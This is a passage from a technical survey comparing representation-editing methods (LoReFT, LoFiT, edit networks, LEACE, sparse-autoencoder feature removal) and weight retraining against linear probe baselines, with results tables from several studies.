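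Such a system can easily beat the model's own answers. Researchers would have to compare it with an ordinary classifier trained on the same states and labels to find out whether it also beats the probe ceiling. The most detailed study of an edit network does not include that comparison.

### Writing a prediction into a state

A yes-or-no answer depends on the margin u·h, where h is the final hidden state after normalisation. Suppose a linear probe of the same state computes w·h + b. An edit can add the probe's score to the state along u:

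h′ = h + α(w·h + b)u

The new margin is

u·h′ = u·h + α‖u‖²(w·h + b)

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. If α is large, the second term outweighs the first and the model gives the probe's answer in nearly every case. Qwen3-0.6B, which replied YES to all 1,200 logic problems, would then do about as well as the probe, and its output matrix would only turn the probe's verdict into a word.

An edit network with a nonlinear part can beat the linear probe ceiling, for instance by solving the XOR task and storing the result along one direction. But a nonlinear probe of the same size might do just as well without any edit.

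### LoReFT

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *ReFT*, introduced a widely used edit called LoReFT:

Φ(h) = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The r rows of the matrix R are directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, and Rh gives the state's coordinates along them. The edit replaces these coordinates with Wh + b, which it computes from the whole state. Training sets R, W and b by gradient descent through the frozen layers. With r = 4 and states of 4,096 numbers, R, W and b contain 32,772 numbers in total, about eight times as many as a steering vector. According to *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), r = 4 is often enough. A simpler variant, DiReFT, computes h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b). The edit that copied a probe's score into the margin is a DiReFT edit with r = 1.

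Both edits are linear, so they can't raise the linear probe ceiling of the layer they edit.

Wu and colleagues tested how much it matters that the edit depends on the input. They trained four versions of the edit on maths word problems and averaged each version's accuracy over four datasets.

| Edit | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Add a fixed vector: h + Rᵀb | 31.3% | 39.5% |
| Overwrite with constants: h + Rᵀ(b − Rh) | 37.1% | 47.4% |
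| Add a prediction: h + Rᵀ(Wh + b) | 42.9% | 49.3% |
| LoReFT: overwrite with a prediction | 42.6% | 49.6% |

LoReFT beat the fixed vector by 10 to 11 points. But overwriting the coordinates with constants, which needs no more trained parameters than the fixed vector, achieved about half of that gain in the smaller model and most of it in the larger one. So some of LoReFT's advantage may come from erasing the coordinates' previous values. The comparison slightly favours LoReFT, because all four versions used settings tuned for it.

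For classification, Wu and colleagues trained LoReFT together with a small classifier that reads the final layer of RoBERTa, an older language model. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, the larger version of RoBERTa averaged 88.2, compared with 88.6 when they retrained all of its weights. So a small edit can make a frozen model's states nearly as useful to a classifier as full retraining does. The comparison doesn't include the same classifier trained on unedited states, so it doesn't show how much of the 88.2 is due to the edit.

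They also ran something close to Hewitt and Liang's control task. They paired 256 arbitrary ID numbers with random words and trained an edit that overwrites a single direction with a constant. With this edit at layer 20, LLaMA-13B recalled the pairs almost perfectly, although the edit had only 5,121 trained parameters. The model can't have known these pairs beforehand, so a small number of trained parameters is weak evidence that an edit only draws out what a model already knows. However, memorising 256 pairs is much easier than learning a rule that works on new cases.

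### LoFiT

Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LoFiT*, went back to fixed vectors but trained them. Their method adds a vector v to the output z of selected attention heads:

z ← z + v

LoFiT chooses which heads to edit by training factors that scale each head's output up or down, with a penalty that pushes most of the factors towards zero. It then keeps the 3–10% of heads with the largest factors, discards the factors, and trains one vector for each selected head. Each vector is the same for every token of every input, so it can't encode the classification of any particular input. This makes LoFiT a useful control for edit networks.

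The tests used at most 500 training examples per task. On multiple-choice TruthfulQA, Llama 2 7B scored 28.4% without an edit, 33.4% with Inference-Time Intervention and 58.1% with LoFiT. The choice of heads explains little of the difference between the two methods. When Yin and colleagues trained vectors for the heads that Inference-Time Intervention had picked, accuracy was 57.1%. Training the vectors at the same heads also raised accuracy on Gemma 7B and Llama 2 13B, by 24 to 27 points.

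These results make the failures of untrained vectors look less conclusive. When a difference-of-means vector corrects few answers, a trained vector in the same place might still have worked. Nobody has tried LoFiT on the triage cases, so whether it would help there is unknown.

### An edit network that chooses explanations

In *You Only Pass Once*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) trained an edit network on αNLI, a test of everyday reasoning. Each item gives two observations and two possible explanations, and the model has to choose the more plausible one. For example, the observations might be that Sam left a window open and later found the floor wet, and the explanations might be "it rained" and "Sam bought a lamp".

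Luo and colleagues call their edit network "the probe", although it changes the states it reads. It is a small MLP that computes

h′ = h + a‖h‖e

The direction e has length 1, and both e and the strength a depend on h. In the main experiment, a is at most 0.3, so no single edit exceeds 30% of the state's length. The network edits three middle layers at five positions: the last token of the prompt and the tokens a quarter, a half, three quarters and seven eighths of the way through. It learns from the correct answers and has 3.6 million trained parameters for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

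| Model | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.9% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 50.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.0% | 77.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.5% | 82.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | 74.6% | 77.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 73.7% | 73.8% |

The gains are largest for the models that did worst. The Mistral result is hard to compare with the others because its edit network trained for one pass over 5,000 items, while the others trained for three passes over 15,000.

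An indexing error in the code also applied the edit meant for the last token to padding (filler tokens that make all inputs in a batch the same length) in about 45% of the training items. This seems to have done little harm. Correcting the positions at test time raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 72.8% to 73.1%, and retraining with the correct positions raised accuracy by less than a percentage point in a smaller run.

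### Learning the task or repairing the answers

Two results suggest that, at least in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, much of the gain had a simpler source than the edit network itself learning which explanations are plausible. The network could have learned a good deal about this, since it had millions of parameters and was trained on 15,000 labelled items.

The more direct one comes from swapping the two explanations. A model that chooses by content should then change its answer from "1" to "2", or the reverse. The unedited model's answer changed on only 5% of items, so it was almost always choosing by position. (Luo and colleagues don't name the model, but a figure this low is possible only if accuracy is near 50%, which rules out the larger models.) A model that sticks to one position is right in exactly one of the two orders. If it does this on 95% of items, its average accuracy over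 both orders must be between 47.5% and 52.5%, whatever its hidden states contain. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the 50.8% baseline about what the model had computed.

With the edit, the model's answer changed on 78% of items when the order was reversed. On the other 22%, it gave the same answer both times and was right in one order, which adds 11 points of accuracy. If the edited model is right 72.5% of the time in each order, it must be right on about 79% of the items where its answer follows the content.

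LoFiT provides the other evidence. Luo and colleagues trained several kinds of edit on the same 5,000 items, and the table gives each kind's accuracy on 1,532 new items.

| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 50.8% | 66.6% | 77.6% |
| Edit network, one pass through the data | 72.5% | 75.5% | 80.7% |
| Edit network, three passes | 70.7% | 76.0% | 80.3% |
| LoFiT, three passes | 72.6% | 78.3% | 81.4% |
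| LoReFT, three passes | 76.0% | 79.7% | 82.2% |

(LoReFT's score for the 3-billion model comes from a second attempt with a lower learning rate. The first failed to learn and scored 50.9%.)

LoFiT matched the edit network at 1.5 billion parameters with about 4,400 trained numbers. Its vectors are fixed, so every distinction between items has to come from the frozen model's own computation, and the model must already have encoded enough about the explanations to reach 72.6%. The fixed vectors are stronger evidence than LoFiT's small size, since 4,400 numbers are more than enough to store a linear classifier of a hidden state. The edit network could do its own classifying, but this brought no visible advantage.

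The small gain from extra training supports the same conclusion. One pass through 5,000 items raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 19.7 points, and three passes through 100,000 items, sixty times as much training, raised it by 22.9. An edit network learning the task from scratch would probably have kept improving for longer, though a limit on what the edit can express could also explain the plateau.

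A threshold shift could account for some of this gain, as it did for most of the gap in the logic experiment. If the model favours one position by a roughly constant amount, subtracting that amount from its margin would make its answers follow the content and change when the explanations swap positions. Luo and colleagues report neither the AUROC of the unedited model's margin on αNLI nor its accuracy after such a correction, so we can't tell how much of the 22-point gain could have come from fitting a single number. LoFiT can't settle this either, because a fixed vector can also shift a threshold.

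Repairing a preference for one position explains only part of the gain, however. The 7-billion model had no such extreme preference and still gained 5 points. The edit trained on αNLI also affected other tasks in the 1.5-billion model. It raised accuracy on PIQA, a test of practical physical knowledge, from 68.7% to 72.9%, but lowered it on HellaSwag, where the model picks the more likely continuation of a text, from 73.6% to 69.9%. Repair alone should not have lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, since the model already did fairly well there. The edit must also have learned something that helps on αNLI but reduces accuracy elsewhere.

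Input-dependent edits didn't reliably transfer better than fixed ones. Luo and colleagues took edits trained on αNLI and tested them on HellaSwag and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts. The table gives the accuracy without an edit and how many points each edit added or removed.

| Test and model size | No edit | Edit network | LoFiT | LoReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, 1.5B | 74.1% | −3.6 | +0.7 | −4.1 |
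| HellaSwag, 7B | 86.0% | +0.9 | −2.6 | −21.5 |
| BoolQ, 1.5B | 72.2% | −2.8 | −5.7 | −12.0 |
| BoolQ, 7B | 81.7% | +0.6 | −2.6 | −16.3 |

LoReFT was the most accurate of the three edits on αNLI but did worst on the other two tasks. That would be odd if its extra accuracy on αNLI came from using general knowledge better.

### The missing classifier

None of these results compares the edit network with a probe. The appendices include no plain classifier trained on any layer to choose the right αNLI explanation. The paper's only plain classifiers predict whether a text contains enough information to answer a question.

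The test would take little compute. Three layers and five positions give 15 hidden states per item, and researchers could train an MLP about the size of the edit network on those unedited states, with the same 15,000 labels. A score near 72.5% would mean that the edit had brought the answers up to the level of a probe. A much higher score would mean that the edit left readable information unused, which seems quite possible, because retraining the model through LoRA reached 78.5% with the same labels. If the classifier scored well below 72.5% even after careful tuning, the frozen layers after the edit would have to be contributing something that the classifier couldn't learn from the same states. That would be evidence that the edit beats the probe ceiling, but nobody has produced such evidence so far.

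### Information moved and information lost

An edit that improves one answer can interfere with other uses of the same hidden states. Luo and colleagues also used the hidden state to detect texts that lack the information needed to answer. Their detector scores a state h by d·h, where d is a fixed direction equal to the difference between the average states for texts with and without that information. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the detector uses the state at layer 18, after two of the three edited layers. Its AUROC on HellaSwag fell from 0.919 to 0.836 when the edit network was switched on.

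The edit might have destroyed the information, or it might have moved it to where the detector's fixed direction no longer picked it up. To undo the edit, Luo and colleagues trained a small network, which they call a map:

M(h) = h + Uσ(Vh)

V reduces the state to 64 numbers, σ is a smooth nonlinear function, and U turns the result back into a change to the full state. The map was trained without labels on αNLI texts, each run with and without the edit, to turn the edited state into the unedited one. On HellaSwag, which was not used in training, the map raised the detector's AUROC from 0.836 to 0.888.

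By the data processing inequality, the map can't have added information about the label, because its only input is the edited state. Whatever let the detector reach 0.888 was in that state all along. At least 0.052 of the 0.083 drop therefore came from information that had moved. The remaining 0.031 may be lost, or the map may simply have failed to recover it. (The test has only about 250 texts, which gives each AUROC a standard error of roughly 0.02, though comparisons on the same texts are more precise than that.)

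The αNLI results show no sign of loss. The detector scored 0.962 on unedited states, 0.913 on edited ones and 0.944 after the map. Luo and colleagues also trained small MLPs with labels directly on the edited states, and these scored 0.972 to 0.979.

Other edits disturbed the detector more, and maps trained for them recovered most or all of the drop.

| Edit to Qwen2.5-1.5B | Detector on αNLI, edited | After the map | Detector on HellaSwag, edited | After the map |
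|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit network | 0.913 | 0.944 | 0.836 | 0.888 |
| LoFiT | 0.784 | 0.947 | 0.751 | 0.872 |
| LoReFT | 0.730 | 0.971 | 0.738 | 0.892 |

LoFiT's fixed vectors could disturb the detector's ranking because nonlinear layers lie between the edited heads and the layer that the detector reads. LoReFT overwrites eight coordinates at every layer, yet on αNLI the map brought the detector back to slightly above its unedited score, so the rest of the state must have held the same information as those coordinates.

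The HellaSwag and αNLI tests are somewhat artificial because Luo and colleagues made the uninformative texts by swapping in unrelated sentences, and a detector might respond to those sentences rather than to whether the text contains an answer. They repeated the test on SQuAD 2.0, where people had labelled which questions the text could answer. The AUROC fell from 0.836 to 0.782 with the edit and rose to 0.811 with a map, which is the same pattern with smaller numbers.

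The map is meant to restore the unedited state, so it also undoes improvements. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the edit network raised the detector's AUROC on αNLI from 0.985 to 0.995, and the map lowered it back to 0.986.

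## Removing features from a representation

An edit can also remove a feature from a hidden state. Removal can't add information about the label, by the data processing inequality, but it has raised some classifiers' accuracy by more than 25 points because they relied on a feature that stopped predicting the label at test time. A probe trained on suitable labels can learn to ignore the same feature without any edit, and so far edited models have at best roughly matched such probes.

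### Deleting a direction

The simplest way to remove a feature is the projection Liu applied to Llama, h′ = h − (d·h)d, which subtracts the component of the state h along a unit vector d. Unlike adding a steering vector, this changes each state by a different amount, so it can change how a fixed probe ranks the cases.

The right direction to delete isn't obvious. In the earlier example h = (y + n, n), suppose y is now a concept to remove (0 or 1, equally often) and n is something unrelated. The best probe for y has weights (1, −1), but the difference of means is (1, 0).

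| Edit | Resulting state |
|---|---|
| None | (y + n, n) |
| Delete the probe's direction | (n + y/2, n + y/2) |
| Delete the difference of means | (0, n) |
| LEACE | (n + ½, n) |

Deleting the probe's direction leaves half of y in each number, so a new probe could still partly detect y. *Null It Out* (2020) handles this with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier for the concept, deletes that classifier's direction, trains another classifier on the result, and so on. In the example, a second round would delete everything that remained, including n.

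INLP can be wasteful in practice too. *LEACE* (2023) reports that after 20 rounds of INLP had deleted 360 dimensions from BERT's states to remove part-of-speech information, a classifier could still beat always guessing the most common tag. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) instead deletes a single direction, the difference of means, and reports that this is about as effective against linear classifiers of gender as 35 rounds of INLP.

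### What LEACE guarantees

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) hides a concept from linear classifiers while changing the states as little as possible on average. For a concept with two values, its formula reduces to

h′ = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·δ)] δ, with w = Σ⁻¹δ

Here μ is the average of all the states, Σ is their covariance, and δ is the difference between the two groups' averages. The vector w is the direction of a linear probe. LEACE therefore measures the concept along the probe's direction and removes it along the difference between the averages. In the example, it removes only y. For BERT's 18 part-of-speech tags, it deleted 17 dimensions.

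After the edit, both groups have the same average state. *LEACE* proves that this is exactly the condition under which no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss, including the logarithmic loss that logistic regression minimises. Equal averages are sufficient because a linear classifier's average score within a group equals its score for the group's average state, and with a convex loss, the average loss over the group is at least the loss at that average score. So if the groups share an average, the classifier can do no better than giving everyone that one score.

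The guarantee doesn't cover accuracy or AUROC. Suppose a linear score is −1 for two thirds of group A, 2 for the other third, and 0 for all of group B. Both groups average 0, so logistic regression would learn nothing from the score. But a threshold at −0.5 classifies two thirds of A and all of B correctly, which is 83% accuracy if the groups are equally large. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC. Nonlinear probes may also recover the concept.

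### Switching off learned features

A sparse autoencoder offers another way to choose what to delete. It writes a state as

h = Σᵢ fᵢ(h)vᵢ + b + ε(h)

where vᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(h) is how active the feature is, b is a constant, and ε(h) is whatever the autoencoder fails to capture. Switching off feature i subtracts fᵢ(h)vᵢ. Most features are inactive on any given input, so the edit leaves many states unchanged. People can also look at the texts or images that activate a feature and judge whether it should matter for the task.

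### How deletion can raise accuracy

Suppose a state contains two features whose errors are independent. The core feature matches the label in 85% of cases, both in training and in a balanced test. The misleading feature matches it in 95% of training cases but only 50% of test cases.

A logistic probe with plenty of training data weights each feature by its log-odds of being right, which is ln(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.7 for the core feature and ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9 for the misleading one. The probe therefore follows the misleading feature whenever the two point to different classes.

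| Classifier | Training data | Balanced test | Test AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe fitted on training data | 95% | 50% | 0.68 |
| Same probe, misleading feature deleted | 85% | 85% | 0.85 |
| Probe fitted on balanced data, no deletion | 85% | 85% | 0.85 |

Deleting the misleading feature raises test accuracy by 35 points. AUROC rises too, so the gain does not come only from a threshold shift. But a probe fitted on balanced data reaches 85% with that feature still in place. The probe might do better if the states held other useful features, since fitting can put weight on those as well as take it off the misleading one.

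The training labels don't show that one of the features will stop predicting the label at test time. The deletion helps because it supplies that information. If the correlation had held, the same deletion would have lowered the score by 10 points. Any comparison with a probe ceiling must therefore use the ceiling for the test conditions, because a probe fitted under different conditions is much easier to beat.

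Deletion can also help a refitted probe when labels are scarce. An irrelevant yes-or-no feature has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching ten balanced labels perfectly. Among 4,096 such features, about four will match by chance, and a probe may give them more weight than a core feature that matches the label 85% of the time. Deleting the irrelevant features beforehand prevents this, but it requires knowing which ones they are. With enough labels, the probe can learn to ignore them without deletion.

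### Refitting the last layer instead

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested an alternative that deletes no features. They trained networks on data with a misleading feature, froze everything except the last layer, and replaced that layer with a logistic regression, in effect a new probe of the network's final states. They fitted it on a smaller set in which every combination of label and misleading feature was equally common.

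The task in Waterbirds, one of the four datasets, is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. About 95% of the training images show the bird against its matching background, water or land. The table gives accuracy on the worst-performing group, such as waterbirds on land, and mean accuracy with groups weighted by their frequency in training.

| Dataset and misleading feature | Worst group, original | Worst group, refitted | Mean, original | Mean, refitted |
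|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA hair colour: gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI: negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments: groups mentioned | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

As in the worked example, the new layer does much better where the correlation breaks and somewhat worse where it holds.

Kirichenko and colleagues also ran a deletion test, but they edited the images rather than the hidden states. They trained one network on waterbirds that always had a matching background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images and 94.0% when they replaced the background with plain grey. For a network trained with a 95% match, the figures were 73.8% and 93.7%. Removing the background did about as well as refitting the last layer. It scored roughly a point higher, but this is not evidence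 that deletion beats a probe, because the test images differed. Greying out the background also required knowing which pixels belonged to the bird, which is extra information about each image.

Refitting fails when the network never learned the core feature. In another experiment, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 on top and a harder image below, and only the lower one reliably indicated the label. When the digit predicted the training label perfectly, the networks scored 0% on their worst group. A refitted layer still recovered the core feature well when the lower image was another digit or a clothing item, but not when it was a photo of a car or truck. Deleting the digit's features wouldn't have helped in the car-or-truck case either. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*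 and found that it can improve performance on the worst group but remains susceptible to misleading features.

### SHIFT: human judgement in place of labels

Refitting needs balanced labels, which aren't always available. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) developed a method called SHIFT for this situation in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained a linear classifier on the states of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so from the labels alone, the task could have been about either profession or gender.

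Using sparse autoencoders at many points in the model, the researchers found 67 features with a large effect on the classifier's output. They inspected each one, judged 55 irrelevant to profession, such as features that promote female-associated words, and switched those 55 off. "Gender match" is how often the classifier chose the profession that was paired with the person's gender in training. The ideal is 50%, because the test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

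| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender match | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then more training on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced labels, no deletion | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With the same labels, the edited system beat the ordinary probe by 27 points, and by 31 after further training. Marks and colleagues needed no labels that separated profession from gender, which makes this the best case for deletion so far. But the edited system only matched the classifier trained on balanced labels. Its overall accuracy was a negligible 0.1 points higher, and its accuracy on the worst group was slightly lower. The edits came before some of the model's nonlinear layers, so they could in theory have made the professions easier to separate than in the unedited model, but there is no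 sign in these results that they did.

The human judgements worked at least as well as choosing features with balanced labels. Marks and colleagues also used balanced labels to find the 55 features with the strongest effect on gender predictions. Switching off those features gave the same 88.5% accuracy as switching off the human-chosen ones, but a lower worst-group score of 62.9%. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports a further improvement from specialised autoencoders, but it also chose features with balanced labels, and anyone who has those labels could train the probe on them instead.

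### Editing an image classifier

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, tested how removing features affects a classifier that nobody had fitted to the task. CLIP is trained to match images with captions. It classifies an image by comparing the image's final vector with the vectors for captions such as "A photo of a waterbird" and picking the closest.

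Joseph and colleagues switched off features that were more active when the misleading attribute was present. They chose the cutoff on validation images, using either a strict rule or a relaxed one that let other groups lose up to 4 points. The CelebA task here was to classify gender, with blond hair as the misleading attribute.

| Worst-group accuracy | No edit | Strict rule, best layer | Relaxed rule, best layer |
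|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 22.4% | 24.6% | 36.6% |
| CelebA | 77.8% | 81.1% | 86.7% |

Switching off random features changed these scores by about a point at most, so the choice of features mattered, but the gains are small. The CelebA percentages are consistent with a group of 180 images. If that was the group's size, the strict rule corrected six of them at the best of 12 layers.

Joseph and colleagues did not train a linear probe on CLIP's states, so their study can't show that editing beats one. Editing seems unlikely to beat a probe on Waterbirds, where the edited model still misclassified nearly two thirds of its worst group. Kirichenko and colleagues' 92.9% is only a loose guide to how a CLIP probe would score, because it came from a different network that had been trained on the bird images. Some of the gain from editing could also come from a shift in the threshold between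 "waterbird" and "landbird", which an AUROC would have revealed.

Deleting features worked better against typographic attacks, in which someone writes the name of a wrong class on the image. Joseph and colleagues switched off 495 of 49,152 features in the last layer. Accuracy rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79% on three test sets, and fell by 0.7 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

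An existing defence leaves the image states unchanged and adds a learned token to the captions, which changes the classifier. It scored 73%, 66% and 83% on the three test sets, about the same as the edit. The two together scored 73%, 67% and 88%, so adding the edit to the new captions helped mainly on the third test set. A probe trained on attacked images would be a stronger competitor, but the study doesn't include one.

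### When the erased concept is useful

In many datasets, the feature that people want to erase helps predict the label in the test data as well as in training. *LEACE* gives an example from BERT's states for biographies from many professions. A profession classifier scored 79.3% on the original states and 77.3% after LEACE erased gender. Refitting the classifier to the edited states raised this only to 78.1%.

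Erasure made the classifier fairer. Within a profession, the classifier recognised different shares of the women and the men, and erasure reduced the typical gap from 0.198 to 0.084. The gap rose to 0.158 after refitting. Equal averages across all biographies don't guarantee equal averages within one profession, such as nursing, and a refitted classifier can use the remaining differences. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* contrasts LEACE's condition, which covers all cases together, with one that applies within each class of the task.

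Nonlinear erasure aims to prevent any classifier, linear or nonlinear, from recovering the concept. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an encoder to turn the state into a new representation Z that is independent of the concept, together with a decoder that rebuilds the original state from Z and the concept's value. If both succeed perfectly, Z keeps everything in the state except the concept. The proof assumes that everything else in the state is independent of the concept, which isn't true when the concept is gender and the state also encodes profession, because the two are correlated. It also doesn't guarantee that training will reach this ideal.

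After Simai and colleagues erased gender from BERT's states, a gender classifier scored only 56%, close to chance, while profession accuracy was about 74%. At the same level of erasure, the best earlier nonlinear method kept about 61%, even though it used profession labels. The new method is clearly better than other ways of erasing gender, but it doesn't beat a probe. In a separate experiment on the same collection of biographies, ordinary logistic regression on unedited BERT states reached 79.3%, which suggests that nonlinear erasure lowered profession accuracy by roughly 5 points.

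## Retraining the weights

Steering, edit networks and feature removal all leave the model's weights fixed. Retraining changes the weights, so it also changes the probe ceiling. A retrained model has new hidden states, and a probe of them can beat every probe of the old ones. The remaining limit is the accuracy of the best possible classifier of the input.

Retraining has had a modest advantage over probing. When Liang, Cheng and Wajid gave both methods the same 400 labels, retraining beat a probe of the frozen model by 3 to 8 points, but probes trained on many more labels did better than either. Retrained models can also lose most of their advantage on data from a new source.

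### Fixed features and learned features

A linear probe combines features that the frozen layers have already computed. For some tasks no combination works, however many labeled examples the probe is trained on. The standard example is parity, which is 1 if an odd number of bits in some set are 1, and 0 otherwise. XOR is the parity of two bits.

Suppose each input has 60 random bits and the label is the parity of five of them. There are 5,461,512 ways to choose the five. If the labels are coded as +1 and −1, any two of these parities are uncorrelated, so they behave like perpendicular directions in a space of functions. A linear regression on N fixed features can produce only an N-dimensional part of that space. The share of variance it explains (R²) for one parity is the squared length of that parity's projection onto this part. For perpendicular directions, the squared lengths add up to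 at most N:

average R² ≤ N / 5,461,512

With 4,096 features, the average is below 0.1%. This holds however the features are computed, as long as they don't depend on which parity is the label.

A network with trained weights needs only five hidden units. It can count the ones among the five relevant bits and bend its output up or down at each step, as the XOR layer did once. But training may not find those weights. *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020) proved that gradient descent can learn such parities with a two-layer network under certain input distributions, while linear methods on fixed features can't learn them efficiently. Those distributions contain some information about which bits matter. Without it, learning parities can be hard for gradient descent too.

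The bound covers linear probes but not edits. A steered network isn't a weighted sum of fixed features, so an early edit could in principle make the later layers compute the right parity, depending on what those layers do. Also, few practical labels resemble the parity of arbitrary bits.

The engineering sketches give a more realistic measure of what trained weights contribute. Liang and colleagues put the same sketches through eight pretrained models and copies of each with random weights, then trained the same kind of linear probe on the representations from both. The table gives macro-F1 for classifying the relation between two shapes and whether the whole sketch has too few, enough or too many constraints.

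| Classifier | Relation between shapes | Status of the sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, raw coordinates | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Linear probe, random weights | 0.48–0.55 | 0.68–0.69 |
| Linear probe, pretrained weights | 0.68–0.72 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Boosted decision trees, raw coordinates | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Pretraining raised the probe's score by 0.17 to 0.22 on relations but by only 0.04 to 0.05 on sketch status. The decision trees' scores confirm that the information was already in the input, and pretraining made it easier for a linear probe to use.

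Retraining can also make a model keep detail that it would otherwise lose in practice. Badger's decoder recovered about six times as much of a 512-token text from a transformer trained to retain its input as from Qwen3-0.6B. An edit would have to achieve a similar improvement with the same layers that made the text hard to recover.

### When an edit is a weight change

Some edits are equivalent to weight changes. As in the XOR example, adding a fixed vector v to the input h of a layer that computes Wh + b has the same effect as changing the layer's constants from b to b + Wv. A linear edit that replaces h with h + Ah has the same effect on Wh as changing the weights from W to W + WA.

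Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, extended this comparison to a transformer's MLP, which has a nonlinearity between two sets of weights. In its simplest form, the MLP computes hidden units m = φ(W₁h) and outputs y = W₂m. For a small shift Δh of the input, the output changes by approximately

Δy ≈ W₂DW₁Δh

where the diagonal matrix D contains the slope of φ at each hidden unit. Small changes to the weights give

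Δy ≈ W₂D(ΔW₁)h + (ΔW₂)m

Both approximations are first-order, so they ignore products of small changes. A shift with W₁Δh = (ΔW₁)h would reproduce the first term of the weight update. The formula for the shift has no counterpart to the second term, (ΔW₂)m, which comes from changing how the MLP writes its hidden units back into the model after the edit.

The correspondence is looser than an "equivalence", the term Adila and colleagues use. An MLP usually has several times as many hidden units as h has numbers, so there may be no Δh that satisfies W₁Δh = (ΔW₁)h for every unit. The required shift also changes with h, so a fixed vector generally can't provide it. But if W₂DW₁ is invertible, some shift produces any small Δy for a given input, including the supposedly missing term. Simple edits before the MLP therefore can't produce that term, but an edit network that can compute a suitable shift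 for each input might.

Adila and colleagues conclude that edits should come after the whole block, where they apply to the sum of the MLP's output, the attention output and the skip connection, which carries a layer's input forward unchanged. An edit right after the MLP can add to the MLP's output directly, but it misses the other two parts. In a small Llama model, the MLP's output had only 40–70% of the magnitude of the whole block's output.

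### What each method can express

An edit after the block still can't do everything that retraining can, and the reverse is also true. Let x be the input to the MLP and F(x) its hidden units, so that the block outputs x + W₂F(x). Adila and colleagues compare three ways to change this function while F stays fixed:

- retraining W₂ gives x + (W₂ + ΔW)F(x)
- a linear edit of the output gives (I + A)(x + W₂F(x))
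- doing both gives (I + A)(x + (W₂ + ΔW)F(x))

Retraining can't change the x term, because the skip connection has no weights. The edit can change it, but has to apply the same matrix to x and to W₂F(x). The two together can produce Bx + CF(x) for any matrix C and any invertible B, by setting A = B − I and ΔW = B⁻¹C − W₂. (The published proof inverts B − I in the last step, apparently by mistake, but the conclusion holds.)

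An example where the input is a single number x shows why this matters for classification. Let F(x) = max(0, x) and W₂ = 1, so the unedited block outputs x + max(0, x).

| Change | Slope when x is negative | Slope when x is positive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 |
| Linear edit | any β | 2β |
| Retrained W₂ | 1 | any |
| Both | any | any |

Suppose x is spread evenly between −2 and 2, and a case is positive if x is below −1 or above 1. After any linear edit, the output only rises, only falls or stays constant as x increases. One threshold on that output can classify at most 75% of cases correctly, and the AUROC is 0.5. Retraining W₂ to −2 turns the output into −|x|, and a threshold at −1 then classifies every case correctly. Retraining has raised the linear probe ceiling of the block's output, which no linear edit of that output can do.

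In a language model, W₂ compresses thousands of hidden units into fewer outputs. The MLP may therefore compute a useful feature that a linear probe can't recover from its output. Retraining W₂ can make that feature available to the probe.

But edits might still match a retrained model, because the proposition covers only one block with linear edits and fixed hidden units. A nonlinear edit network could also turn x + max(0, x) into |x|, because each x gives a different output. Later layers can do something similar, as in the XOR example. Ordinary retraining also changes W₁, and therefore the hidden units, so it has more freedom than the proposition allows.

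### How close edits come to full retraining

Adila and colleagues call their method steering, but it has little in common with adding a difference of means. After every block, they replace the hidden state h with h + UVh, where V reduces h to 8 numbers and U turns these into a change to the full state. The edit depends on the input, and gradient descent trains U and V on labelled examples, much as in LoReFT. For Llama 3.2 1B, U and V contain about half a million trained numbers across all blocks, or 0.04% of the model's size.

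The researchers tested the method on six tasks: yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ), pronoun puzzles (WinoGrande), science exams, two sets of maths problems, and nested operations on lists (ListOps). The table shows each method's average accuracy minus that of full retraining, in percentage points.

| Model | LoRA | LoReFT | Trained vector after every block | Linear edit after every block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
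| Llama 3.2 1B | −2.2 | −6.5 | −2.6 | −0.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −1.7 | −10.9 | −4.7 | −0.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | +0.8 | −4.7 | −3.4 | −0.9 |

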